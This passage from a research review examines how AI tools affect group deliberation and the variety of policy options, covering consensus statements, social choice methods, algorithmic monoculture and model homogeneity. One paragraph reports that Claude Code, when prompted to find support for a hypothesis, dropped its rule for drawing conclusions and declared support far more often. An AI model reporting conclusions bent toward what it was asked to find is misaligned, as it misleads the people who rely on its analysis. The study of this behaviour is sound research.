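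To find out how much each side influenced the statements, Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. They then estimated the minority's weight, *w*, in this equation:

$$s_{\text{statement}} = w\,s_{\text{minority}} + (1-w)\,s_{\text{majority}}$$

Each *s* is a position on the line. On average, 29 percent of a group's members were in the minority. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. If the majority's opinions were at 1 and the minority's at −1, the statement would move from 0.42 to 0.28, closer to the minority but still on the majority's side.

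This is good evidence that the machine didn't simply ignore dissent. However, the weights are averages, so particular statements could still have left a minority out. Because the line has only two ends, the study also measured the balance between two sides, not how many positions a statement contained. For example, a proposal to lower the voting age only for local elections would probably land somewhere in the middle, where the measure couldn't distinguish it from a lukewarm opinion.

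People's own views moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

Separate groups can also move in the same direction. In a virtual citizens' assembly, a representative sample of 200 people from the UK discussed the same nine questions in small groups. The researchers found some evidence of a shared shift on five of them. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent. They found no evidence that bias in the machine's statements caused these shifts, so the groups may have been responding to similar arguments.

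### Does a search for common ground leave positions out?

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe (2025) that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason freely with one another. On this view, even Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

Members see the machine's group statements instead of each other's opinions, so a position that one member wrote down may never reach the rest of the group if the statements omit it. In an ordinary meeting, the others would at least have heard it.

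The risk probably grows with the size of the group. Tessler and colleagues warn that a system seeking approval from a very large group might produce short, bland statements. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one of them about tariffs, and had models summarise them. Every model's summary was less representative of people who thought they held a minority view than of everyone else. The models wrote ordinary summaries, without the Habermas Machine's simulated vote or round of critiques.

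In reply, the 2024 paper argues that a group statement can contain several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement" without sharing all of them. The 2026 paper adds that common ground can mean a statement of what the group agrees on and where it still disagrees, which could set the agenda for a later debate.

This reply works for statements that set out the disagreement. A council told that its members agree on winter beds but not on conditions for permanent flats would see both positions. But the machine selects statements for their expected approval, not for how many positions they cover. Nobody has shown how often its winning statements set out a disagreement this way. A fairly simple way to find out would be to count the positions in the opinions and then in the statements.

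### Several statements instead of one

Another approach is to represent the group with more than one statement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that condenses many opinions into a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the people. A language model writes the statements and predicts how each person would rate them.

Suppose 20 residents have written to the council. Eleven want more shelter beds, five want permanent flats without conditions and four want a ban on camping in parks. The council asks for four statements, so each must represent five people. In each round, the method looks for the statement that some group of five remaining people would rate most highly, judged by the lowest of their five ratings. It adds that statement to the list, sets those five people aside and repeats. The ratings here are invented and run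 from 0 to 6.

| Round | Statement added | People it represents | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More shelter beds | Five supporters of shelter beds | 6 |
| 2 | Permanent flats without conditions | All five supporters of flats | 6 |
| 3 | More shelter beds, in a second version | Five more supporters of shelter beds | 6 |
| 4 | More shelter beds, and a ban on camping while beds are free | The last supporter of shelter beds and all four supporters of a ban | 4 |

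The five supporters of flats get their own statement, which they might have lost if the council had asked for only one. The four supporters of a ban are one person short of the five needed for a statement. The fifth person grouped with them would rate an outright ban at only 2, so the group gets a compromise statement instead. If the council asked for five statements, each would represent four people and the ban would appear on the list.

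With *n* people and *k* statements, the method guarantees that no group *S* could point to a statement *α* and a rating *θ* for which all of the following hold:

$$|S|\ge \frac{n}{k},\qquad u_i(\alpha)\ge\theta,\qquad u_i(\omega(i))<\theta\quad\text{for every } i \text{ in } S$$

Here *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s rating and *ω*(*i*) is the statement that represents that person. If every member of a group large enough to deserve a statement would give some other statement at least a certain rating, then at least one member rates the statement that represents them that highly. The guarantee assumes that the model writes the best possible statements and predicts ratings perfectly. In tests, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

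Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They produced five statements from the opinions of 100 US residents, then asked another 100 people to rate them. After they matched each person to a statement, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. A list that GPT-4o wrote when simply asked for five representative statements did nearly as well, at 78.

The trial also shows that a guarantee based on group size can leave out small groups. GPT-4o's simple list included a call to make abortion a crime in all cases. Five of the 100 people gave that statement the highest possible rating and gave a lower rating to the statement that represented them on the other list. The guarantee didn't protect them because a group was entitled to a statement only if it had at least 20 people.

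A later version by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, limits the total word count and divides it in proportion to support. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, the majority's view gets nine-tenths of the space. They consider a list that gives both views equal space potentially "highly misleading". Proportional space makes sense for a report on what the public thinks, but a council looking for options needs to see the tenth person's proposal as clearly as the majority's.

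Boehmer and colleagues also tested how well different lists represented 41 residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, a city in Kentucky. They generated other statements and counted those that pointed to a group the list had failed to represent. These made up 5 percent of the statements for their method, 13 percent when GPT-4o read all the suggestions and wrote the list directly, and 32 percent when it wrote the list without reading them. GPT-4o also estimated the residents' ratings, so this test is weaker evidence than the abortion trial, in which people gave the ratings.

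### Questions before the discussion

An AI system can also help people prepare without contributing opinions of its own. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

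Everyone first read a neutral introduction and rated the policy. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and ask what they thought, what they knew, what they were only assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then held a discussion by text.

The main measure was the Discourse Quality Index, which scores messages on seven aspects, such as how well people justify their views and whether they respect counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected alone. The chatbot improved scores in groups whose members disagreed at the start, but made no clear difference in groups without opposing views.

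The chatbot also led more people to change their rating of the policy before the discussion: about 30 percent did, compared with 23 percent of those who reflected alone and 17 percent of those who watched the video. At that point, chatbot users also reported slightly more empathy for their opponents than people who had reflected alone. By the end, people in all three conditions had changed their ratings by about the same amount.

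The discussions then brought opinions closer together. The gap between a group's two most distant members shrank by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale in discussions that followed the chatbot, 0.45 in those that followed solitary reflection, and 0.37 in those that followed the video. Li and colleagues tested whether each drop differed from zero, which doesn't establish that the drops differed from one another.

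A group can raise its quality score by moving towards agreement, without considering more positions, because one of the seven aspects scored is how much people try to build consensus. The language model that ran the chatbot also scored the messages, although the researchers checked its scores against another model and human raters.

Some chatbot users made new proposals. In a discussion of Medicaid, one suggested that people who were ill could do 10 to 15 hours of light volunteering instead of meeting the full work requirement. The researchers measured message quality and people's attitudes, not the range of positions. They could count such proposals in the transcripts to see whether they were more common after people used the chatbot.

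*AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), a small pilot, measured the range of perspectives that 29 people considered when making ethical decisions with AI forbidden, optional or compulsory. Those required to use AI considered a wider range than those forbidden to, by 1.13 standard deviations. With only nine and ten people in these two conditions, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.1 standard deviations. Making AI optional had no effect on the average range. The study measured each person's range separately, so those required to use AI may all have added the same perspectives.

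Other researchers have tried AI facilitators that intervene during the discussion. The one in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) encouraged groups to discuss the options more evenly and never recommended one. Some participants found its messages disruptive. The researchers note that discussing options evenly can waste time if some are clearly worse, but people who disagree about values will often disagree about which options are worse. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares a facilitator for the whole group with one for each member, using a hiring task in which members hold different facts about the candidates. That task has a correct answer, so it is better suited to testing whether groups share information than whether they consider conflicting values.

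### Proposals that nobody has made

A group can also miss an option because the question excludes it. Fish and colleagues give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could choose only to leave the European Union or stay in it, though many might have preferred something in between. Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI mediator could propose a plan that no participant had put forward, but they did not test this.

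The closest experiment is in *PolicyPad*, where Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked 22 experts in mental health and law to write rules for how a chatbot should respond to people seeking help in those fields. The rules govern an AI system rather than the public, but they raise similar questions, such as when a client's safety should outweigh their privacy. The experts worked in eight small groups, each spending 25 minutes on one part of the rules with the PolicyPad program and 25 minutes on another part with a simpler program.

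| | Simpler program | PolicyPad |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document for drafting rules | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot that follows the draft rules | Yes | Yes |
| Example conversations inside the document | No | Yes |
| Automatic check against principles for good rules | No | Yes |
| Suggested rules based on the experts' edits | No | Yes |
| Novel rules | 10 (18.2%) | 40 (51.9%) |

With PolicyPad, experts who disliked one of the chatbot's answers could bring it into the document and rewrite it together. PolicyPad then suggested a rule that would produce the new answer. So the AI usually turned the experts' judgment into a rule rather than proposing something they hadn't thought of. But one expert said that even imperfect suggestions gave the group ideas for other rules.

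A rule counted as novel if it went beyond OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for their models and the principles from earlier workshops with legal experts. GPT-4.1 first removed rules that were unlikely to be novel, and two of the researchers judged the rest. One novel rule was to refer users to a lawyer if they wanted to share confidential information. The experts considered the rules from the two programs about equally important.

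This is good evidence that groups went further beyond the published rules with PolicyPad, but it doesn't show how much the groups differed from one another. If all four mental health groups had written the same new rule, it could have counted as novel four times. There are signs of such overlap, since a principle supplied with PolicyPad, about drawing on professional practice, prompted three of the four mental health groups to discuss the same counselling technique.

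The experts also accepted every rule that the program suggested and rarely challenged each other. That may do little harm among colleagues with similar training, but a council whose members disagree about values would have more reason to question the suggestions. The study can't separate the effect of the AI's suggestions from the effect of the example conversations, which a group could use without AI.

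In *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), students in two university courses wrote rules on using AI for coursework. The program asked them to discuss and vote on specific cases, which helped show whether they disagreed about a rule's wording or about what it should allow. They reached more consensus and supported their rules more strongly than students using a version without this structure. As with the Habermas Machine, the main results concern agreement, so they don't show whether the students considered more rules before choosing.

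New proposals may also have little effect if powerful members ignore them. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested AI support in groups of senior and junior members. When the AI posted its own counterarguments, groups took longer to converge and junior members felt less marginalised. When it also paraphrased junior members' private messages for the group, they wrote more but felt less safe and less influential. The researchers learned in interviews that senior members often discounted the AI's messages. So a junior officer's unusual proposal could reach the whole council through such a system yet get less attention than if the officer had made it in person.

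## What changes when many organisations consult the same models?

A council that overlooks an option can still hear about it from another council. This is less likely if both asked the same model, because they may have overlooked the same option. Reliance by many decision-makers on the same or very similar algorithms is called algorithmic monoculture. Most of the theory about it concerns hiring, so the theory applies only partly to policy options.

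### A better tool can leave both users worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider two employers who each choose between their own judgment and a more accurate ranking tool. They hire one person each, in random order, and the second takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate. Employers who use their own judgment make independent mistakes, but those who use the tool get identical rankings.

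Suppose two councils are each hiring a housing director from three candidates, who would be worth 10, 5 and 0 points to either council. A council's own panel ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the tool does so 60 percent of the time. Under the Mallows model, one of the standard ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the average value of a council's hire is:

| | The other council uses its own panel | The other council uses the tool |
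|---|---|---|
| Own panel | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Shared tool | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each council does better with the tool, whether or not the other uses it. But if both use it, each gets 6.18 points, compared with 6.21 if they both used separate panels.

The tool is better at picking a first choice, but when both councils use it, the second can only take the next name on the same list. A separate panel would have a fresh chance to notice the best candidate if the first council passed them over. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7 percent of the time when both councils use the tool, compared with 11.6 percent when neither does.

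The loss in this example is tiny, and a much better tool would remove it. If the tool ranked the best candidate first 69 percent of the time, both councils could use it and average 6.54 points. Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples include a loss of about 4 percent with two employers and a drop from 0.552 to 0.551 with three. The loss also depends on the kind of mistakes people and tools make. In one standard ranking model, sharing a tool has no effect beyond that of the tool's accuracy. In another, with 15 candidates, an employer can do better by using its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

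Later work has mostly made the problem look less serious for hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the welfare loss in a similar market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that employers have a reason to seek independent information if it helps them find people their competitors missed.

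An incentive to choose differently from others may not work as well when a model makes the choice. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues (2026) with games that sometimes rewarded players for choosing differently from each other. When the games did so, people made more varied choices, but language models' choices remained about as similar as before.

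### The same people turned down everywhere

Monoculture can also harm the people about whom organisations make decisions. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, study what they call outcome homogenization, in which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it as

$$H=\frac{\text{share of people whom every decision-maker fails}}{f_1\times f_2\times\cdots\times f_k}$$

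where *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are the failure rates of the *k* decision-makers. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants. If their mistakes were independent, all three would reject about 0.1 percent. If they actually all reject 2 percent, *H* is 20.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared training data makes such failures more common. They trained models to make several different predictions from German credit records and US census data, using either the same people's records or separate samples. Models trained on the same records were generally more likely to fail the same people, although there were exceptions. Their individual error rates were nearly identical to those of models trained on separate samples, so auditing one lender at a time would not have revealed the difference.

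Results were mixed for systems that shared a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. In an experiment with photographs, systems built on a shared foundation model had fewer failures in common than systems trained from scratch. The researchers suspect that training the latter systems from scratch on the same photographs gave them all the same quirks. Sharing a foundation model therefore does not always make organisations fail the same people.

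Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture shuts more people out of work. If three people apply for two jobs, one of them will be left without a job whether or not the employers share a tool, though the tool may change who that is. They acknowledge that the argument depends on a limited number of places, and give film awards as a counterexample, since every jury could choose the same actor.

Every council can adopt the same homelessness plan, whereas a job candidate can usually accept only one offer. Nothing therefore forces the second council to try the next idea on the list. If councils all consult a model that rarely suggests shelters that admit dogs, a homeless dog owner might not find one in any borough.

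### Twenty councils and one overlooked option

Suppose 20 councils are looking for ways to reduce homelessness, and each has a 10 percent chance of finding an option that people usually overlook. If *m* councils search independently, each with probability *p*, and the others all rely on one shared search that succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one council finds the option is

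$$P = 1-(1-p)^m(1-q)$$

If all 20 search independently, the chance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. The table compares this with the chance when they rely on a shared tool, for tools of varying quality.

| How the councils search | Tool finds the option 10% of the time | 30% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 independently | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Ten independently, ten with the tool | 69% | 76% | 88% |
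| All 20 with the tool | 10% | 30% | 65% |
| All 20 independently and with the tool | 89% | 91% | 96% |

A shared tool that finds the option 30 percent of the time triples each council's chance of finding it. On average, six of the 20 councils would find it instead of two. But because they all use the same tool, all 20 would miss it 70 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent if they searched independently. Any council that compared the tool with its own staff would reasonably prefer the tool, and none would see that the chance of at least one council finding the option had fallen.

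The last row shows that the tool does no harm if councils use it in addition to their own searches. The loss occurs when the tool replaces those searches, as in the earlier example of ten people whose range of options shrank.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, and changing them can reduce or even reverse the advantage of independent searches:

- Officials often read the same guidance and attend the same conferences, so 20 human searches are not fully independent and the true figure would be below 88 percent.
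- Councils phrase their requests differently, so 20 conversations with a model amount to more than one search and the chance would be above 10 percent.
- One discovery helps everyone only if councils hear about each other's ideas and take them seriously. If they never did, each council would depend on its own search, and the tool that succeeds 30 percent of the time would simply be better.

After finding an option, councils also learn from trying it. Hedden and Raghavan think a lack of such exploration is perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their model, people repeatedly choose between two options with unknown success rates, always picking the one with the better record so far. Either everyone sees all earlier results, or people are split into several groups that each see only their own.

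Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to produce enough evidence to identify the better option. If a good option starts with a run of bad luck, everyone who shares that record may abandon it. With separate records, another group may have better luck and keep trying it.

A shared system can avoid this problem by deliberately trying uncertain options, or with the help of a minority of users who ignore its advice. It can also pool information from many independent sources. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, a shared tool that pooled everyone's information made better choices than separate tools. A network of councils could do something similar by collecting each council's own proposals before consulting a model, although that might take as much work as doing without the model.

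In these models, as in the earlier simulations of group problem-solving, everyone agrees on what counts as success. Separate trials would help councils learn what each policy does, but could not show which result they should want.

### Do models from different companies differ enough?

The 20 councils could also split up among models from four companies. If each model had a 10 percent chance of finding the overlooked option, independently of the others, the chance that at least one found it would be 34 percent. If all four models always missed the same options, the chance would still be 10 percent.

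*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared 22 models with 102 people on three creativity tests: listing unusual uses for objects such as a fork, producing chains of associated words, and naming ten unrelated words. Wenger and Kenett chose tests with short, structured answers so that a shared writing style would affect the results less than it would in stories.

Wenger and Kenett found that individual models did as well as people or better, but different models' answers were much more alike than different people's. They limited their statistical tests to seven models, each from a different developer, so similarities between related models, such as versions of Llama, could not explain the result. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but people's answers still varied more.

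*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports similar overlap across a large set of open-ended prompts. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the paper reports that the answers formed two main clusters. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests that overlapping training data probably contributes to such similarity, since many developers use text from the same collections of web pages.

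The evidence for the "hivemind" is weaker than the name suggests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) examined 750 new metaphors about time and contradicted the original study's claim that they form two clusters. It also criticises that study's baseline, which compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts. Two metaphors about time will naturally be more alike than a metaphor about time and a holiday plan. The original study did not measure how similar people's answers to the same prompts would be. The reanalysis found a smaller effect, though some excess similarity remained.

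Using models from different companies seems to add some variety. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in 13 languages. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. Measured as one minus similarity, the distance between answers was about 75 percent greater across models than within one. People's answers varied even more.

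It is less clear whether different companies' models are becoming more alike. Patel and colleagues compared embeddings of whole answers and found that they were. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used 25 measures of content and form and found that, from 2024 to 2026, each model's own answers became more alike, but answers from different models did not. Current models tended to make similar points in different words. The study also found that embeddings of whole answers only partly capture content. The two results may therefore reflect different aspects of the same answers, and neither shows that the range of policy options is shrinking.

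Giving a model different identities also produces less variety than asking different people. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors, then had three models write as each participant, using details such as age, education and first language. Every set of simulated metaphors was less varied than every human set, including the set from people who had received AI ideas.

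Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest, with 75.3 percent of the diversity of the people who wrote without AI. Raising the temperature helped up to a point. GPT-4o mini produced more variety at a temperature of 2, but about one word in seven was gibberish. Dong and Yakura compared one model family at a time with the human groups, so their result does not show how varied the work would be if people divided themselves among the three families. It does suggest that no single provider's model can replace a varied group of people.

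Models that suggest similar ideas can also make different decisions. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play a game in which companies race to develop AI and repeatedly choose between a slow, safe approach and a fast, risky one. Some models that took risks about equally often responded quite differently to a competitor or to falling behind. The researchers call the findings exploratory, and some models made mistakes tracking the game. Still, councils that use different models might make different choices from the same list of options, though this would not help if every list left out the same option.

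### What happens as more people adopt a model?

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, published in November 2026, more directly addresses what happens when a population adopts AI. Participants wrote very short stories or proposed scientific explanations for odd events, such as stars disappearing one by one. The researchers collected 50 answers for each of eight tasks under each of several working arrangements, then mixed answers from people with and without AI to simulate every level of adoption from zero to 100 percent.

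With a single model, Qwen3, the effect depended heavily on how people used it:

| How people used the model | Effect on the group's variety as adoption rose |
|---|---|
| Copied its answer | Fell most steeply |
| Edited its draft, or had it finish theirs | Fell, but less than with copying |
| Took ideas from it and wrote the answer themselves | Ended higher than without AI for scientific explanations, and slightly lower for stories |

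Copying was the worst arrangement for the group's variety, but it was also the most attractive to each person because it improved quality the most and saved the most time.

The researchers then replaced Qwen3 with a system that combined five models from different developers with a range of personas. This usually produced more varied answers, and in several cases the group's answers were most varied when only some people used AI. The result is encouraging for organisations that want to use several providers, but because the system introduced the different models and personas together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

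Early adoption may also look safer than it is. In the earlier example of a pool that mixed people's and GPT-4's ideas, the first AI ideas made little difference to diversity and later ones made much more. The researchers calculate diversity in much the same way, so a trial in two councils might show almost no narrowing even if adoption by all 20 would cause a lot.

This kind of simulation assumes that AI adopters are a random sample and that everyone else works as before. In practice, the most overworked officers might adopt AI first, or people might imitate colleagues' AI-assisted proposals. Either would change the curve. The study has no data on people choosing for themselves whether to use AI.

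### When an agent chooses the method

Organisations also give models longer assignments, such as analysing data before a policy decision. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents would analyse the same data in the same way. They drew on an earlier project in which 73 research teams examined whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, each did the task 20 times, with no memory of earlier attempts.

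The agents used a range of methods. Codex's choices were about as varied as those of the human teams, with an average of 18 statistical estimates per attempt compared with 16 per team. Claude Code produced 53 per attempt. No agent's statistical model exactly matched a human team's, but the results were broadly similar, and most estimates showed no clear effect of immigration.

This is good evidence that AI doesn't always narrow how people approach a problem. However, attempts that each contain many estimates can still be similar to one another. Codex used the same basic statistical technique in 95 percent of its attempts. Both agents also differed from people in the same direction when they combined several survey questions into an overall score. The researchers suspect this is because both agents tend to choose a more uniform set of questions.

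The agents' conclusions were easier to influence than their calculations. When the prompt included an anti-immigration view, the agents changed some of their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of attempts that concluded it was supported rose from 10 to 90 percent. The estimates hardly changed, but Claude Code left out the rule for drawing a conclusion from them.

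A shared prompt could matter as much as a shared model. Suppose 20 ministries all use an agent to study whether a benefit discourages work. They might use many different methods and still reach the same conclusion because they all copied a leading question from the same template.

Methods could also become more uniform if people leave more of the choice to AI. Burtch found little narrowing in how contestants approached programming problems, but expects more where users trust a model's judgment over their own. Policy staff who know little about statistics might be more likely to do that than contestants who are competing to win.

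### Chatbots compared with web search

Officials who stop asking a chatbot may turn to a search engine, so it is useful to compare the two. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, free speech and historical events in 12 countries. They asked about each topic in 200 different ways and divided the answers into about 70 million claims. They then grouped claims with the same meaning and measured their diversity as

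$$D_S=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of claims in group *i*. If four claims about homelessness are equally common, the score is 4. If one makes up 85 percent and the other three 5 percent each, the score is about 1.8, because most readers would see the same claim.

The models' outputs generally became more varied over the three years in every family tested except Qwen, one of the four. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains over earlier versions. This counts against the view that newer models necessarily offer a narrower range of information.

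Even so, all the models were less varied than a set of up to 40 web pages from a simple Google search on each topic. The web pages scored 3,110 on average and GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621, so the search results were at least 18.7 percent more varied than any model's answers. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a University of Copenhagen news article about the study, describes GPT-5's answers as at least 18.7 percent less varied, but by these scores they were about 16 percent less varied.

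Large models gave less varied answers than small ones. Models that could draw on web pages gave more varied answers than the same models without them, and the gain was larger for topics from countries whose search results were already varied, such as the United States. For five of the eight countries the researchers examined more closely, the models' claims reflected English Wikipedia more than Wikipedia in the local language. An official in one of those countries who asked in English could therefore miss views that are common locally.

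The study shows that more variety is available on the web, but it did not measure how much of it people see. Few people read 40 pages, and everyone who types the same words into Google may see the same few results at the top. If 20 officers all read only the first page, they could end up with less varied information than if they each asked a chatbot in their own way.

Wright and colleagues also counted claims without checking whether they were true or relevant, so some of the extra variety on the web could come from mistakes. A claim about homelessness is not necessarily an option for dealing with it. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may have narrowed the gap with search or overtaken it.

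### Could the narrowing feed on itself?

People publish text they have written with AI, and developers train new models on text from the web. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews research showing that models lose variety when trained on other models' output, and that people who use models produce more similar work. These findings suggest a loop in which the range of ideas narrows with each generation of models and users.

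A simple calculation shows what such a loop would require. Suppose 5 percent of texts about homelessness mention changing the zoning rules, each new model mentions the change 80 percent as often as its training texts do, and models write half of all new texts. Each new model learns only from the latest texts. If people mention the change as often as the texts they have just read, its share falls by a tenth each time:

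$$s_{t+1}=0.5\,s_t+0.5(0.8\,s_t)=0.9\,s_t$$

After ten rounds, only 1.7 percent of texts would mention it. But if people keep mentioning it 5 percent of the time because they know about it from their own work, the share settles at about 4.2 percent. In the first case, most of the decline comes from people following the models, not from the models' share of the texts.

Published models of the process also depend on such choices. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) analyses writers who repeatedly adapt to a language model that may in turn learn from their writing. It compares a shared model with personalised ones and works out when personalisation can preserve differences between writers. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that using a variety of models can reduce long-term loss of knowledge. Both papers identify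 ways to weaken the loop, but these may not work on the real web as they do in a mathematical model or a controlled test.

Observed trends do not clearly show a feedback loop. In Wright and colleagues' study, the range of claims models made mostly grew from one generation to the next, even as AI-written text spread online. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* found that individual models had become more repetitive, which is more consistent with a loop. Developers also changed their training methods over the same years, so neither trend isolates the effect of AI-written training text.

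Researchers could look for a feedback loop between models and council reports by tracking particular options over time. For example, they might record how often council reports mention zoning for single rooms and how often successive models suggest it, then check whether officials who use those models stop mentioning it before those who don't. A decline only among officials who use the models would suggest that the models were responsible, whereas a decline in both groups might only mean that councils had tried the idea and dropped it.

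## What has been shown to keep the range of options wide?

Researchers have tested ways for users, tool designers, employers and model developers to keep ideas varied. In the tests described here, people and models produced things like stories, slogans, product ideas and new uses for car parts. None of the tests involved a value-laden decision, so the results show whether a measure keeps ideas varied in general, which may not be the same as keeping conflicting values on a council's list.

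### Users and teams: writing one's own ideas first

In two experiments, people wrote down their own ideas before they consulted a model, and the ideas still became more alike.

In Jo and Raghavan's story experiment, everyone had up to five minutes to outline a story alone. The outlines were about equally varied in every group. Half the participants then got access to GPT-5 Mini, and their finished stories were significantly more alike than unaided ones in 9 of 14 embedding-based comparisons.

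In *Partnering with Generative AI*, people in one group wrote an idea for reusing part of a car in at most ten words, and GPT-4.1 then rewrote it. The average distance between each idea and the centre of the others fell from about 0.50 to 0.31. Some of that drop may have occurred because the new versions were longer and shared one writing style. But in 90 percent of a sample of 20 conversations, people also accepted the rewritten idea without developing it further.

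Neither experiment had a group that did the same task but consulted the model first, so writing first may still reduce the loss. There is a hint of this in Jo and Raghavan's second experiment, in which people wrote product pitches without outlining them beforehand. When people worked for a quality bonus, the finished pitches kept 42 to 68 percent of the AI drafts' extra similarity over unaided texts, depending on the embedding model, while the finished stories kept 22 to 32 percent. The story outlines might explain the difference, but the stories were also longer and left more room for changes.

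A team can prevent narrowing more reliably by keeping everyone's first list. In the earlier example of ten people, the range of options would not have shrunk if they had added the model's options to their own lists instead of replacing those lists. This assumes that people try just as hard on the first list when they know a chatbot will help later.

### Tool designers: asking questions instead of rewriting

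*Partnering with Generative AI* also tested whether a different kind of help would preserve variety. In its first experiment, 486 people in the UK looked for new uses for car features such as cameras, sensors and seats. Some worked alone, while others chatted freely with GPT-4.1, had it rewrite their idea, received suggestions from it, or answered its questions.

In the question version, GPT-4.1 first offered facts and analogies to help people think of alternatives. After they chose one, it asked questions to help them develop the idea. One person wanted to use car cameras for video calls, learned from the chatbot that the cameras could work in low light, and turned the idea into a security system.

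| Type of help | Diversity of ideas | Quality (1 to 7) | Mental effort (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.343 | 2.68 | 57 |
| Free chat | 0.378 | 2.70 | 50 |
| Rewriting | 0.309 | 3.11 | 41 |
| Suggestions | 0.333 | 2.78 | 58 |
| Questions | 0.379 | 2.96 | 60 |

Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas' quality. Questions led to more varied ideas than rewriting did, and to better ideas than people had alone. The questions took much more effort than rewriting, but about as much as working without help.

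Free chat kept ideas as varied as questions did, but did not clearly improve them. The researchers suspect that some of this variety came from people who did not stick to the task. Similarly, if council officers proposed options unrelated to homelessness, those options would raise a diversity score without helping anyone choose.

In a second experiment, 640 people were asked to suggest products that would appeal to students and cost less than £40. The question group's ideas were again more varied than those from one-step rewriting, by 0.39 standard deviations, but less varied than those from free chat, by 0.48. They were 0.49 standard deviations better in quality than unaided ideas, while free chat again brought no clear improvement. Questions therefore seem to be a good compromise between quality and variety.

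It is also unclear how much the questions contributed, because the version of the chatbot that asked them supplied facts and analogies too. Li and colleagues' chatbot for policy discussions also relied on questions, but they did not count positions.

### Tool designers: personas, constraints and separate sessions

Designers can also change how a tool requests ideas from a model. Terwiesch and colleagues asked GPT-4o in several ways for product ideas for college students and compared the results with ideas from real students. The table shows the diversity score *D*, which is one minus the average similarity between ideas.

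| How GPT-4o produced the ideas | Diversity | Gap to students' own ideas (0.773) |
|---|---|---|
| A different random persona in each of 20 sessions | 0.757 | 0.016 |
| A new solution to a problem that a student had identified | 0.739 | 0.034 |
| A different random constraint in each of 20 sessions | 0.735 | 0.038 |
| Short drafts first, then changes to make them more varied | 0.698 | 0.075 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 | 0.087 |
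| Plain request for a long list | 0.679 | 0.094 |
| Two rounds of making each idea bolder | 0.575 | 0.198 |
| One idea from each separate session | 0.452 | 0.321 |

One persona was a nursing student who works night shifts, and one constraint was that the product had to fold flat into an envelope. Both gave GPT-4o a different starting point relevant to the task. The sonnets also made each prompt different, but they had little to do with products and made little difference to the ideas.

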